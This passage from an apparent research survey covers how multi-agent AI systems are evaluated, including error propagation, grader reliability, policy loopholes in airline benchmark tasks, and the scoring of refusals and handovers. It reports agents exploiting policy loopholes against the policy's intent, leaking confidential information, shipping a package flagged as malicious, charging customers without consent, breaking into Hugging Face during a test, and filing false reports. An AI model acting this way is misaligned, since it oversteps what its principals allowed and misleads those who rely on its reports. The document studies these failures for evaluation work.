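*MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal, and that model graders given the same final response and correct answer disagreed about the cause of a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) presents 22 incident reports from an agent system in regular use. None of the failures set off an alarm, and they went unnoticed for between hours and months. The paper recommends recording how long each failure went unnoticed and who found it.

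### Errors inside successful team runs

A team of agents can make mistakes and still reach a correct result. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, examined 1,828 team traces for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call, a click on the wrong link or an invented fact. They found at least one such error in 54.3% of the 258 successful runs and 75.2% of the 1,570 failed ones.

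Successful runs had 0.9 of these errors on average, and failed runs had 1.8. Part of the gap comes from the mix of systems, because one software team contributed 223 failed runs, with 785 errors in total, and no successful ones. The study reuses 1,048 of Cemri and colleagues' traces, so it isn't fully independent of their work.

Huang and colleagues then classified what happened to each of the 3,044 errors:

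| What happened to the error | In successful runs | In failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 15% | 21% |
| The same agent found another route | 10% | 15% |
| A supervisor or planner redirected the work | 16% | 9% |
| Another agent repaired it | 2% | 1% |
| Nobody corrected it, and it affected later work | 23% | 17% |
| It was trivial, or ended in a retry, a timeout or luck | 34% | 37% |

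Agents seldom repaired each other's mistakes. Teammates without a managing role corrected only 42 errors, and supervisors or planners dealt with another 298. Together these were 11% of all errors, while agents corrected or worked around 35% themselves. This gives little support to the hope that adding agents will catch more errors, although a team with a dedicated checker might do better.

The share of errors that went uncorrected was slightly higher in successful runs than in failed ones, so a correct final answer is poor evidence that the agents noticed their mistakes. In some tasks, the error doesn't affect the part of the answer that the test checks.

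To see whether the errors mattered, Huang and colleagues restarted recorded runs at the point of an error, both with the faulty step left as it was and with it corrected. When MetaGPT, a team of agents with fixed roles, answered general-knowledge questions, 1% of the failed runs succeeded after a restart without a correction and 47% succeeded with one. Corrections brought clear gains in four of seven settings. In one of the other three, on school mathematics, 42% of the failed runs succeeded without a correction, so many of the original failures were due to chance.

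The gains may overstate how much the errors mattered, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections while many of the teams ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. On a question with a single answer, a correction from a stronger model may have supplied much of the solution.

The count of errors is probably too low. Two people reviewed 45 traces, and both agreed with the grader on 64 of the 73 errors it had marked. They also found 21 errors it had missed, though only five were found by both. This review covered whole traces, unlike Cao and colleagues' review, so it could reveal omissions.

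### Agents that work for different parties

In all of these teams, the agents share a goal. An airline may also have to deal with a customer's personal agent, which seeks the lowest price and has no duty to help the airline. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held information the others couldn't see. The 488 scenarios include legal work, security incidents, auctions and contract negotiations.

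The failures fell into 20 kinds under four headings: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. Some agents never contacted the agent that held a missing document, then filed a report saying nobody had provided it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so false claims went unchallenged unless the rules of the exchange forced a check.

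Noticing a problem wasn't always enough to prevent it. In one software task, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the others to block it, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The same could happen in the rebooking if a checking agent found that the customer hadn't agreed and the payment agent could ignore that finding.

Result and conduct differed most sharply in a dispute over poor service. The two agents agreed on a credit of $24,000 and filed matching records, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But during the talks, the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about who was to blame for the fault. It scored 4 out of 10 on a separate assessment of its conduct.

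Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent against the instructions and interests of the party it represents, rather than giving the group a single score, because the same act can be right for one agent and wrong for another. For example, a negotiator should keep its client's highest price secret, but an agent reporting a security incident should not hide the evidence. The study can show that these failures occur but not how often, because automated tools did most of the labelling and the scenarios were designed to bring out particular problems.

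Conduct also mattered more than the score in a case that METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August 2026. A group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

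## Comparisons of automatic graders with people and verifiable outcomes

The number of violations found in re-examined logs depends on who or what grades them. Programs, model graders and people each suit different parts of a long trace.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses programs, a model grader and people to look for 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding agents. Programs detect seven of them by analysing the code and comparing files, for example to find files that the agent deleted without instructions. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the model grader uses the log to decide whether the agent read the files it needed and no others. The model grader also decides whether the agent wasted computing resources, changed its environment unnecessarily or missed the goal. When a run has changed a non-code file, people decide whether the agent intended the change, because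 running a program can alter such files by accident.

A program applies its rule the same way at every step, but it can't interpret a message that its author didn't anticipate. A model grader can interpret messages, but it may miss something in a long trace. People can also miss things, and they are slow and expensive.

### Assertions compared with the judgment of three people

Shu and colleagues' results for agent teams rely on GPT-4o's verdicts on lists of assertions. To test this method, they had three people judge each of 90 runs from an earlier version of their system, 30 from each domain, and took the majority judgment. The annotators never saw the assertions or GPT-4o's verdicts, so the comparison tests the choice of assertions as well as the grading.

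| Agreement between GPT-4o and the majority | Travel | Mortgages | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| Success from the user's side | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Success on the system's side | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| The supervisor's part | 87% | 100% | 77% |

The figure for software supervisors is probably low partly because the people and the automatic score used different criteria. The people judged whether the supervisor had tried its best to help the user, while the automatic score passes the supervisor if the whole run succeeds or if the supervisor itself was reliable. The people and GPT-4o also each missed problems that the other noticed. The people missed supervisors that kept going back to the user instead of delegating, and GPT-4o missed a supervisor that neglected a thorough code review.

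### Correcting agreement for chance

Agreement looks high whenever most runs pass. Suppose a person and a model grader each pass 90 of 100 rebookings and give the same verdict on 84. Two graders who each passed 90% of the runs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa, the statistic that PARADISE applied to task success, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

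The person and the grader agreed on 82 passes, but the grader found only two of the ten runs that the person failed. A grader that passed every run would have higher raw agreement (90%) but a kappa of 0. If the person and the grader had each passed half of the runs, 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68, and the grader would have found 42 of the 50 failures.

Shu and colleagues report only raw agreement, but their pass rates allow the same correction for chance. For overall success, kappa is 0.91 in software, 0.63 in travel and −0.05 in mortgages. In software, GPT-4o marked seven runs as failures, and the people marked the same seven plus one more. In mortgages, GPT-4o marked three runs as failures and the people marked a different one, so the 87% agreement comes entirely from runs that both passed. For the software supervisors, GPT-4o gave three failing grades and the people gave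 four, again with none in common.

These kappas are very uncertain because so few runs failed. If the one mortgage run that people marked as failed had been among the three that GPT-4o marked as failed, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of −0.05. Over all 90 runs, kappa is 0.68, which suggests that the assertions are a reasonable guide to overall success but doesn't establish that they work equally well in each domain.

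Correcting for chance agreement can also reveal a problem that raw agreement hides. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic check of whether an answer is grounded in the trace with a model grader's verdict on the same question. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the grader accepted 6.4%. These figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so the check and the grader seem to measure different things. The paper concludes instead that the grader applies the check's condition and adds further requirements, but then every answer the grader accepted would also have passed the check, and agreement would have been 85.5%.

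Kappa is also imperfect because it depends on the pass rates. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found a lower kappa for individual criteria than for whole tasks, although accuracy was similar. Evaluators should therefore also publish how many failures a grader found, how many it missed and how many successful runs it rejected.

### Narrow and broad questions

Model graders often agree better with people on narrow questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a grader checks one subgoal at a time. Its kappa with human judgment was 0.84 to 0.92, although these figures are somewhat inflated because the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement. The grader in *The Collaboration Tax* answers broader questions about four stages of teamwork, and its kappa with the majority judgment of four experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The experts also disagreed with each other, particularly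 at the stage where they had to find every invented value in a long transcript.

Open-ended conversation is even harder to grade automatically. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict people's ratings of chatbots on ten qualities, such as empathy and trustworthiness. The best system's average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.17. The rules allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so a leading model might do much better.

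Graders can agree closely even on broad questions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used a detailed guide to score four aspects of an agent's process. Its kappa with human scores was 0.85, nearly the same as the 0.87 among the human scorers, but the comparison covers only 50 turns. People can also agree closely on very long traces if the questions are specific. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where a run can take hundreds of steps, pairs of people decided which subgoal each step served and whether it made progress, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.99.

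### Highly rated conversations with plans that fail

For some tasks, a program can check whether the agents' plan works, which is a stricter test than human opinion. For *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 everyday scenarios in which two agents with different private information have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo may present only if Maya can't attend, and only Maya knows whether she can.

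Each scenario comes in two versions, called paired worlds, that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend. No plan is right in both, so an agent that always offers to take over will fail in at least one of them, even if it sounds kind.

After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan it believes they agreed on. Sometimes the right result is to decline, or to refer the request to somebody with more authority. A program checks feasibility, which requires the two records to match and the plan to satisfy both agents' private conditions. A model grader, Qwen3.8-Max, then checks integrity, meaning whether the conversation supports the plan. It fails a conversation that contains an uncorrected factual error, repeats itself without making progress, contradicts the records or includes stray formatting text. A run that passes both checks is a verified success.

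Kang and colleagues tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, always with Qwen3-8B as the partner. Verified success ranged from 20% for Qwen3-8B itself to 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Qwen3.8-Max also rated, from 0 to 10, how well the tested agent achieved its goal. Of the 2,806 conversations it rated 8 or higher, 1,010 (36%) failed verification.

A high rating was weak evidence of success. About 90% of conversations were rated 8 or higher, and 36% of those failed verification, compared with about 40% of all conversations. If a rating of 8 or higher counts as a pass, the kappa between the rating and verified success is about 0.15. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but GPT-5.6 Luna's verified success rate was 52%.

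The rating and the verification don't measure quite the same thing, because the rating concerns one agent's goal and the plan has to suit both agents. The integrity check is also a model's judgment. But only 336 of the 3,120 runs passed feasibility and then failed integrity, so the program rejected the records of at least 674 of the 1,010 highly rated failures.

The integrity results are less certain than the feasibility results. A second model grader, Kimi-K3, agreed with Qwen3.8-Max on 90% of 240 conversations, with a kappa of 0.78. In all 24 disagreements, Kimi-K3 passed a conversation that Qwen3.8-Max had failed, so grading with Kimi-K3 instead would have raised the success rates. Two experts who read 48 conversations agreed with the program's feasibility verdict every time and with Qwen3.8-Max's integrity verdict 82% of the time. All the conversations came from versions of Qwen3-8B,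 so neither comparison tests the grader on the stronger models.

### Quality scores and task success in ToolTurns

*ToolTurns* compares two kinds of verdict from one model grader, GPT-OSS. The grader rates each dialogue on five aspects, using a separate call for each: correctness (weighted 0.30), consistency, relevance and efficiency (0.20 each), and adaptability (0.10). In another call, it decides whether the agent fully met the user's request.

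The two verdicts ranked nine models very differently. Their rank correlation was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

| | Weighted quality | Efficiency | Correctness | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 (1st) | 0.696 | 0.861 | 56.3% (8th) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 (2nd) | 0.604 | 0.866 | 69.6% (1st) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 (7th) | 0.439 | 0.752 | 67.9% (2nd) |

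GPT-5.4-mini scored well partly because it made the fewest tool calls, 3.6 per dialogue. It handled 28.3% of initial requests without any tool calls and succeeded on only 44.3% of those. The grader is instructed to give an agent that never uses a tool full marks for efficiency "even if tools should have been used". The correctness score doesn't offset this, because it measures whether the agent used tool results accurately, not whether it answered the question.

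If efficiency were left out of the weighted quality score, Claude Opus 4.8 would rank highest, and the score's rank correlation with task success would rise from 0.23 to about 0.52. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.60. Efficiency therefore appears to have caused much of the divergence between the quality score and task success, although these figures are rough because they cover only nine models.

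In one dialogue, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool returned a list of brands that stopped before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests but scored 0.925 for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user the database was unreliable and answered from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests but scored 0.60 for quality. A phone shop might reasonably prefer either agent, depending on how much it minds answers that its records don't support.

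The success verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Their kappa with human judgments was 0.68, compared with a weighted kappa of 0.53 for the five aspects. In one case, a tool converted 11 a.m. Central Time to 8 a.m. Pacific Time because it ignored daylight saving. The agent gave the right answer, 9 a.m., and the grader failed it for contradicting the tool. A program that compared the answer with the tool's output would have made the same mistake. In another case, the grader marked an agent's figures as invented because the part of the trace it received didn't include the earlier request they came from.

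### One grader for efficiency and correctness

Suppose the airline uses one model to grade both efficiency and correctness, and the flight agent makes up a fare instead of looking it up. If the grader doesn't detect this, it gives full marks for correctness and also rewards the agent for making one fewer call. This one error raises two scores, which make up half of the total under the ToolTurns weights, and readers may wrongly take each high score as confirmation of the other.

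A grader's judgment of one aspect can also influence its score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a grader may rate a run as more efficient than it was because the run succeeded. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay grading and found it to varying degrees in all the model graders. In matched comparisons on two sets of essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

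*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the common advice to judge each criterion in a separate call. This prevents one written verdict from influencing the next, but the same model reads the same trace in every call and can misread it in the same way. Separate calls also require each criterion to be defined separately, which can make scores misleading. In ToolTurns, for example, the efficiency grader must ignore whether the answer is correct, so an agent can get full marks for efficiency by doing nothing.

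It is safer for the airline to calculate efficiency without a model grader. A program can count tokens, seconds and tool calls, and the airline can use the totals to work out the cost per safe success. A model grader is useful for explaining these totals, for example by judging whether a repeated search was a sensible retry.

### Choosing a grader for each dimension

A program is the best grader of task success if the task leaves a record and the tester can specify every acceptable result. If the only result is an explanation to a customer, a model grader can check it against specific assertions.

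Evaluating safety usually takes both a program and a model grader, because a program can find a charge but often can't tell whether the customer had agreed to it. Model graders can be consistently wrong about such questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to 2,160 runs from τ²-bench. A model grader that judged the same run twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But graders at the level of GPT-4.1 passed between 9 and 11 of the 11 runs in which people had confirmed that the agent committed to something too early, the same kind of fault as charging a customer who hasn't agreed. Missing all 11 would lower agreement over the 2,160 runs by only half a percentage point.

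The study also tested an evaluator built around the point at which the agent commits to an action, and no model grader did significantly better than this evaluator on these faults. The airline could do something similar by using a program to find each charge and a model grader to check only whether the customer had already agreed to that amount.

A program that checks only the final records would not detect that a plan works by accident. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, Finley and Harper want to use the same table at times that don't overlap. Finley's agent says the times overlap, and Harper's agent accepts this. Both agents then record the same workable plan, so the program passes it. Anyone who read the conversation would notice the agents' misunderstanding and might expect trouble when Finley and Harper turned up.

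People are most useful for checking the other graders, provided they also read runs that those graders passed. Cao and colleagues' precision figures cover only flagged runs, so they don't show how many violations the graders missed. If the airline's agents break a rule in 3% of runs, a random sample of 100 traces will contain about three violations, which is too few to estimate how many a grader misses. The airline can add traces with known faults, such as copies of good rebookings altered so that the charge comes before the customer's consent, and count how many the grader catches.

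## Audits of how tests define a pass

Even an error-free grader gives wrong verdicts if the definition of a pass is wrong. The right verdict is unclear in one case from the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where Anthropic has described the same behaviour both as a better result for the customer and as a departure from what the airline wanted.

### A flight change where the test required a refusal

In one test, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a different flight, and the model passes only if it refuses, because the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. But the policy also lets every customer change cabin, and it allows flight changes in the higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, upgraded the customer from basic economy at the customer's expense and then changed the flight. The run failed, even though the written policy allowed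 each step.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, describes another route to the same result. The agent cancelled the basic economy booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had told it to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to empathy. The agent's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" when a simulated customer had to rearrange a trip after a death in the family.

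In its engineering article on evaluation, Anthropic presents the case as a creative solution that goes beyond what a fixed test can measure, and calls it "a better solution for the user". Anthropic is more critical in the system card, where it writes that the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy and followed the letter of the instructions but not the spirit.

There is a good argument for passing the run. The agent had only the written policy, and no clause forbids an upgrade followed by a flight change. The customer also paid for a ticket that can be changed, like any other economy passenger. Another task in the same test required the agent to upgrade a basic economy booking and then change the flight, so an agent that always refused to do this would have failed that task.

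On the other hand, the airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply because those tickets can't be changed, and it uses the agent to apply that rule, not to find ways around it. After the flight change, the agent could also downgrade the customer again, which might leave the airline with a changed flight and only a basic economy fare. A manager would soon question an employee who did this for every caller.

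Anthropic also tried a clearer policy, which stated that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route. The agent stopped using the loopholes once it knew this purpose, so the airline could have prevented the behaviour with better wording. The original policy did not make the purpose clear, so the failed runs measured the policy's wording as well as the agent.

Anthropic advises evaluators to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This task probably doesn't meet that standard, since one company has described the result in two very different ways.

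Anthropic corrected several faults in the airline tasks, including the loopholes, and ran three of its models on both versions:

| | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones, where Sonnet 4.5 also no longer led the older Opus 4.1. The corrections covered other faults besides the loopholes, so the loopholes may explain only part of the change. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well agents follow a policy.

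### Gaps in the written policy

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for similar problems throughout τ²-bench's airline and retail policies. A loophole here is a point where a competent agent could use the text to justify more than one action. An error in the answer key is different because the required action breaks the policy under any reading. Cao first examined each clause without looking at any runs, then checked which loopholes had affected the runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, the models from the study of corrupt successes.

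The audit distinguishes five kinds of gap and found 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy:

| Kind of gap | Gaps found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | 4 | May the agent cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not change? |
| A clause covers the topic but omits an edge case | 6 | Does a customer with a delayed flight get compensation without changing or cancelling the booking? |
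| A rule depends on something undefined | 4 | Does "within the last 24 hours" include exactly 24 hours? |
| Clear rules may or may not work in sequence | 3 | After an upgrade, may the agent change a former basic economy flight? |
| Clear rules contradict each other | 0 | The only candidate turned out to be an error in the answer key |

Five of the gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Cao could not confirm any effect from the other 12, but they could cause problems in new tasks.

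| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected tasks | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Other 43 tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |
| All 50 tasks | 60.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Cao argues that the affected tasks are not simply harder, because if they were, the strongest model should have lost the least. Instead, GPT-5 lost the most, and leaving out the seven tasks increases its lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Results on these tasks also varied more between repeated runs.

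This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only seven tasks. The standard error of GPT-5's average on them is about 14 percentage points, and the gaps of about five points for the other two models could easily be due to chance. Cao also attributes at least 10 of the 53 failed runs on these tasks to causes other than the policy, such as repeated tool errors or an agent that stated a rule correctly and then broke it.

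The individual cases are more convincing than the averages. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The answer key required a $150 certificate and no change to the booking. GPT-5 treated the clause as requiring a change first, so in one run it changed the flights and then issued the $150 certificate. The run included every required action but scored zero because of the flight change. None of the 12 runs of this task passed. Anthropic treats a task as probably broken if no run passes it after many attempts.

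The retail policy has gaps too, but they affected no scores because the tools closed them. For example, the policy lets an agent modify an order only once, but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts or whether the customer may later cancel or return the modified order. A modification changes the order's status, and the tools then reject any further changes, so agents can't act on different readings of the policy. The retail tools contain 32 checks of this kind, and the airline tools contain 18. According to the airline policy, the tools don't check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation.

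Cao attributes the difference to the airline's rules, which he considers too complicated to build into its tools. With only two domains, the comparison can't separate the effects of complicated rules and permissive tools. Still, the airline in the rebooking example could copy the retail design. If its payment tool had rejected any charge without a recorded confirmation of the amount, the payment agent could not have charged the card early. The programmer would then have to decide what counts as a confirmation, and a mistake there would affect every customer.

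### Repairing or removing faulty tasks

Barres and colleagues at Sierra repaired many of the tasks for τ³-bench in March 2026, using corrections from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and suggestions by other developers, including several from Anthropic. According to Cao's comparison of the files, 29 of the 50 airline tasks changed, including all seven that the audit had identified. A random selection of 29 tasks would have included all seven only 1.6% of the time. But both groups probably looked hardest at tasks that agents kept failing, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than this figure suggests.

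The repairs changed the customers' instructions or the required results but left the policy unchanged. In the task with the $150 certificate, the customer now declines any change to the booking, and the agent passes only if it gives no certificate. The original author and the later maintainers therefore required opposite results under the same clause.

Two other tasks now have opposite answers under the unchanged rules on upgrades. In one, the customer asks for an upgrade followed by a separate flight change, and the agent must do both. In the other, the customer's instruction rules out an upgrade "under NO circumstances", and the agent must refuse the flight change. Cao sees this as the clearest sign that the policy is ambiguous.

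The two answers would both be correct if the policy allowed the upgrade route whenever the customer wanted it. But the policy is unclear on whether that is allowed, and on whether the agent may suggest the upgrade to a customer who hasn't thought of it. Cao proposes a sentence that forbids the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. That would settle both tasks and any new ones like them, but it is also a business decision, since an airline might be happy to sell more upgrades.

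The repaired tasks are fairer, but they no longer test whether an agent will exploit the loophole that Opus 4.5 used, because the simulated customer refuses every upgrade. A higher score on τ³-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent respects the purpose of a policy.

Researchers at Princeton removed faulty tasks instead. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their study of reliability. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the reduced set, some of the excluded tasks had answer keys with wrong passenger details or flight cancellations that the policy didn't allow. Others were ambiguous, or were impossible because their dates had passed.

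The effect on scores is large. The highest success rate Princeton HAL reports is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the reduced set. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the reduced set, because agents no longer looked overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that always fails an impossible task counts as perfectly consistent. Removing tasks also makes the results less precise. With one run per task and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about eight percentage points for 26 tasks, compared with six for 50.

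### One accepted result or several

After removing errors, the evaluator must still decide what should count as a pass. Suppose the customer in the rebooking example will take any Saturday flight that costs less than €100 extra, and flights at nine and at two both qualify. If the test accepts only the nine o'clock flight, a team that books the two o'clock flight fails even though its booking meets the customer's conditions.

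The tester could rewrite the customer's instruction so that only one flight meets it. This keeps the scoring simple, but the test no longer covers flexible customers. The tester could also list both bookings as correct, or replace the list with assertions: the customer has one seat on a Saturday flight, the Friday seat is free again, and the charge is below €100. Assertions allow for results that the tester didn't foresee, but they can also miss mistakes. A team that added travel insurance for €15 without asking would pass unless another assertion ruled out extra purchases.

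Narrow definitions of a pass cause many wrong verdicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four tests of tool use, including τ²-bench's retail tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). Common causes were wrong answer keys, overly exact comparisons of the final state, and checks that accepted only one sequence of steps.

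Leaving the definition of a pass to a model grader can make scores unstable. LiveMCPBench, one of the tests, uses such a grader, and 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute such instability partly to the grader generating new criteria each time.

Cao recommends accepting several results where the policy is unclear and reporting the affected tasks separately. This is fair to the agent but may be unfair to customers. If the test accepts both a refusal and an upgrade followed by a flight change, a team can pass every run while helping one customer and turning away the next with the same request. It is better to correct an unclear policy, and to accept several results when the customer's wishes leave the choice open.

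### Refusals and handovers

Suppose the customer's Friday ticket can't be changed, so the correct final state is the original booking. A test that checks only the database would pass a team that explains the rule, but also one that never replies and one that falsely tells the customer the flight has been moved, because all three leave the booking unchanged.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. Because this agent does the same thing every time, its pass^5 on the airline tasks is also 38%, well above the 20.8% average that Kirgis and colleagues found for real agents.

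Other tests make the opposite mistake by counting every refusal as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues list this as one way tests underestimate agents, and note that some models refuse openly while others stop working on the task.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* avoids both extremes with a simple classification. It compares whether a task required a change to the database with whether one took place:

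| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task required a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| The task required no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

Reporting the four counts separately would expose an agent that does nothing, because it would miss every required action. However, doing nothing would still count as a correct refusal whenever no change was due. Refusal tasks should therefore also require the agent to tell the customer the right reason, much as FraudBench requires the right reason for a handover.

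Tests need a separate rule for scoring handovers to human staff. Suppose an airline tests a team of agents on 100 requests, 20 of which its policy reserves for staff. A team that hands over every request scores 100% if all handovers pass, 20% if only those required by the policy pass, and 0% if none do. The second rule is the most sensible, although it scores a needless handover the same as a wrong booking. The airline can solve this by also reporting how many requests went to staff.

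Handing a case to a human can look responsible even when it is unnecessary. In one retail run from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a safety check rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because the text it received cut off the order's status. The system then ended the run without making the change, under a procedure intended to hand difficult cases to a human. τ²-bench correctly scored this as a failure because the policy allowed the change.

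### Partial credit and turn limits

Rebooking a flight has five main steps: look up the ticket, find a new flight, get the customer's agreement, charge the card and change the booking. A test that requires all five gives a zero both to a team of agents that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last. Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

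Counting steps can reward the worse result in a rebooking. A team that stops after getting the customer's agreement has completed three steps and scores 0.6. A team that goes on to charge the card but fails to change the booking scores 0.8, although the customer has paid €80 for nothing. Partial credit is safer if it depends on what the customer ends up with, or if the charge and the new booking earn credit only when both are completed.

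Evidence also suggests that some steps matter more than others. Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that change the environment, such as a charge, from those that don't, such as a search. For actions that change the environment, each additional departure from a successful run reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. These figures measure the effect on success, not the harm to the customer, but they are another reason to weight steps differently.

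Vaghasiya and colleagues score separately whether the agent used its tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether the outcome was verified, rather than combining these into a single total. Separate scores suit a developer who wants to find faults, but a buyer choosing between teams of agents still needs a definition of a complete success.

A turn limit can make a good run fail, and it can also cause harm. The rebooking takes 12 messages if those between agents count. If the test stopped the run after the tenth, it would end right after the supervisor asked the flight agent to change the booking. The customer's card would already have been charged, but the customer would still be booked for Friday. Without the limit, the team would have delivered the right ticket two messages later.

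The tester can count a run that reaches the time limit as a failure, record it separately as unfinished, or let it continue and report only its length. Counting it as a failure makes sense if real customers would hang up by then. Otherwise, the success score mixes speed with ability. Kirgis and colleagues point out that small gains in efficiency can cause large differences in success when time limits interrupt runs. For the airline, the best choice is to set a generous limit based on how long customers wait and report the share of runs that reach it.

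### Violations that the agents undo

Suppose the payment agent in the rebooking charges the card before the customer has answered, then refunds the €80 when the customer refuses the price. The final state is the same as if the agent had waited for an answer. A test that judges every step would count the early charge as a violation, but one that judges only the final state would not.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators independently judged whether the agent had complied with the policy in 120 runs, and they agreed on only 65%. They then adopted a more lenient rule that counted a run as compliant if its final state was, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.3 because both annotators now judged more runs compliant. The new rule therefore changed the results without making the judgments much more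 reliable.

Some tests don't let an agent recover from a mistake. In a freight task from *DetourBench* (2026), an agent must commit to one of three plans, two of which lead to irreversible failure. The cockpit test is equally strict about violations. This strictness is appropriate when the action is irreversible or the danger was real, whatever happened afterwards.

Tool-Veritas, the test that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, reports success at the first attempt separately from success after the agent corrects a failed tool call. The airline could report violations in a similar way, by counting all early charges and, separately, those never refunded. A team that charges early in 5% of its runs and always refunds the money would then have a violation rate of 5% and an unrepaired violation rate of 0%.

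The strict rule should apply when an agent charges a customer without consent, so a later refund shouldn't turn the run into a pass. A refund can take days, and the customer may be unable to pay for something else in the meantime. The customer's late agreement in the original rebooking doesn't repair the early charge either. A mistake that affected nobody, such as a seat reservation cancelled a second later, can reasonably count as repaired.

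### The customer's goal and the airline's goal

The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study marked a run as a pass if it achieved the user's objective. This criterion works only when users are entitled to what they want, and the callers in FraudBench are not. A customer service test has to count only the goals that the policy allows.

The policy can still support two verdicts, depending on whether the evaluator goes by its wording or its purpose. If the customer in the rebooking had a basic economy ticket, the results under the rules from τ²-bench would be:

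| Standard | The team refuses | The team upgrades the ticket and changes the flight |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets the flight they want | Fail | Pass |
| The team stays within the wording of the policy | Pass | Pass |
| The team respects the apparent purpose of the policy | Pass | Fail |

Judging an agent by the policy's purpose protects the airline from loopholes but holds the agent to an unwritten rule. It is fairer to the agent to judge it by the policy's wording, which makes the airline responsible for writing what it means. Since clearer wording was enough to stop Opus 4.5, the airline should write the purpose into the policy before testing and hold every team to the new text.

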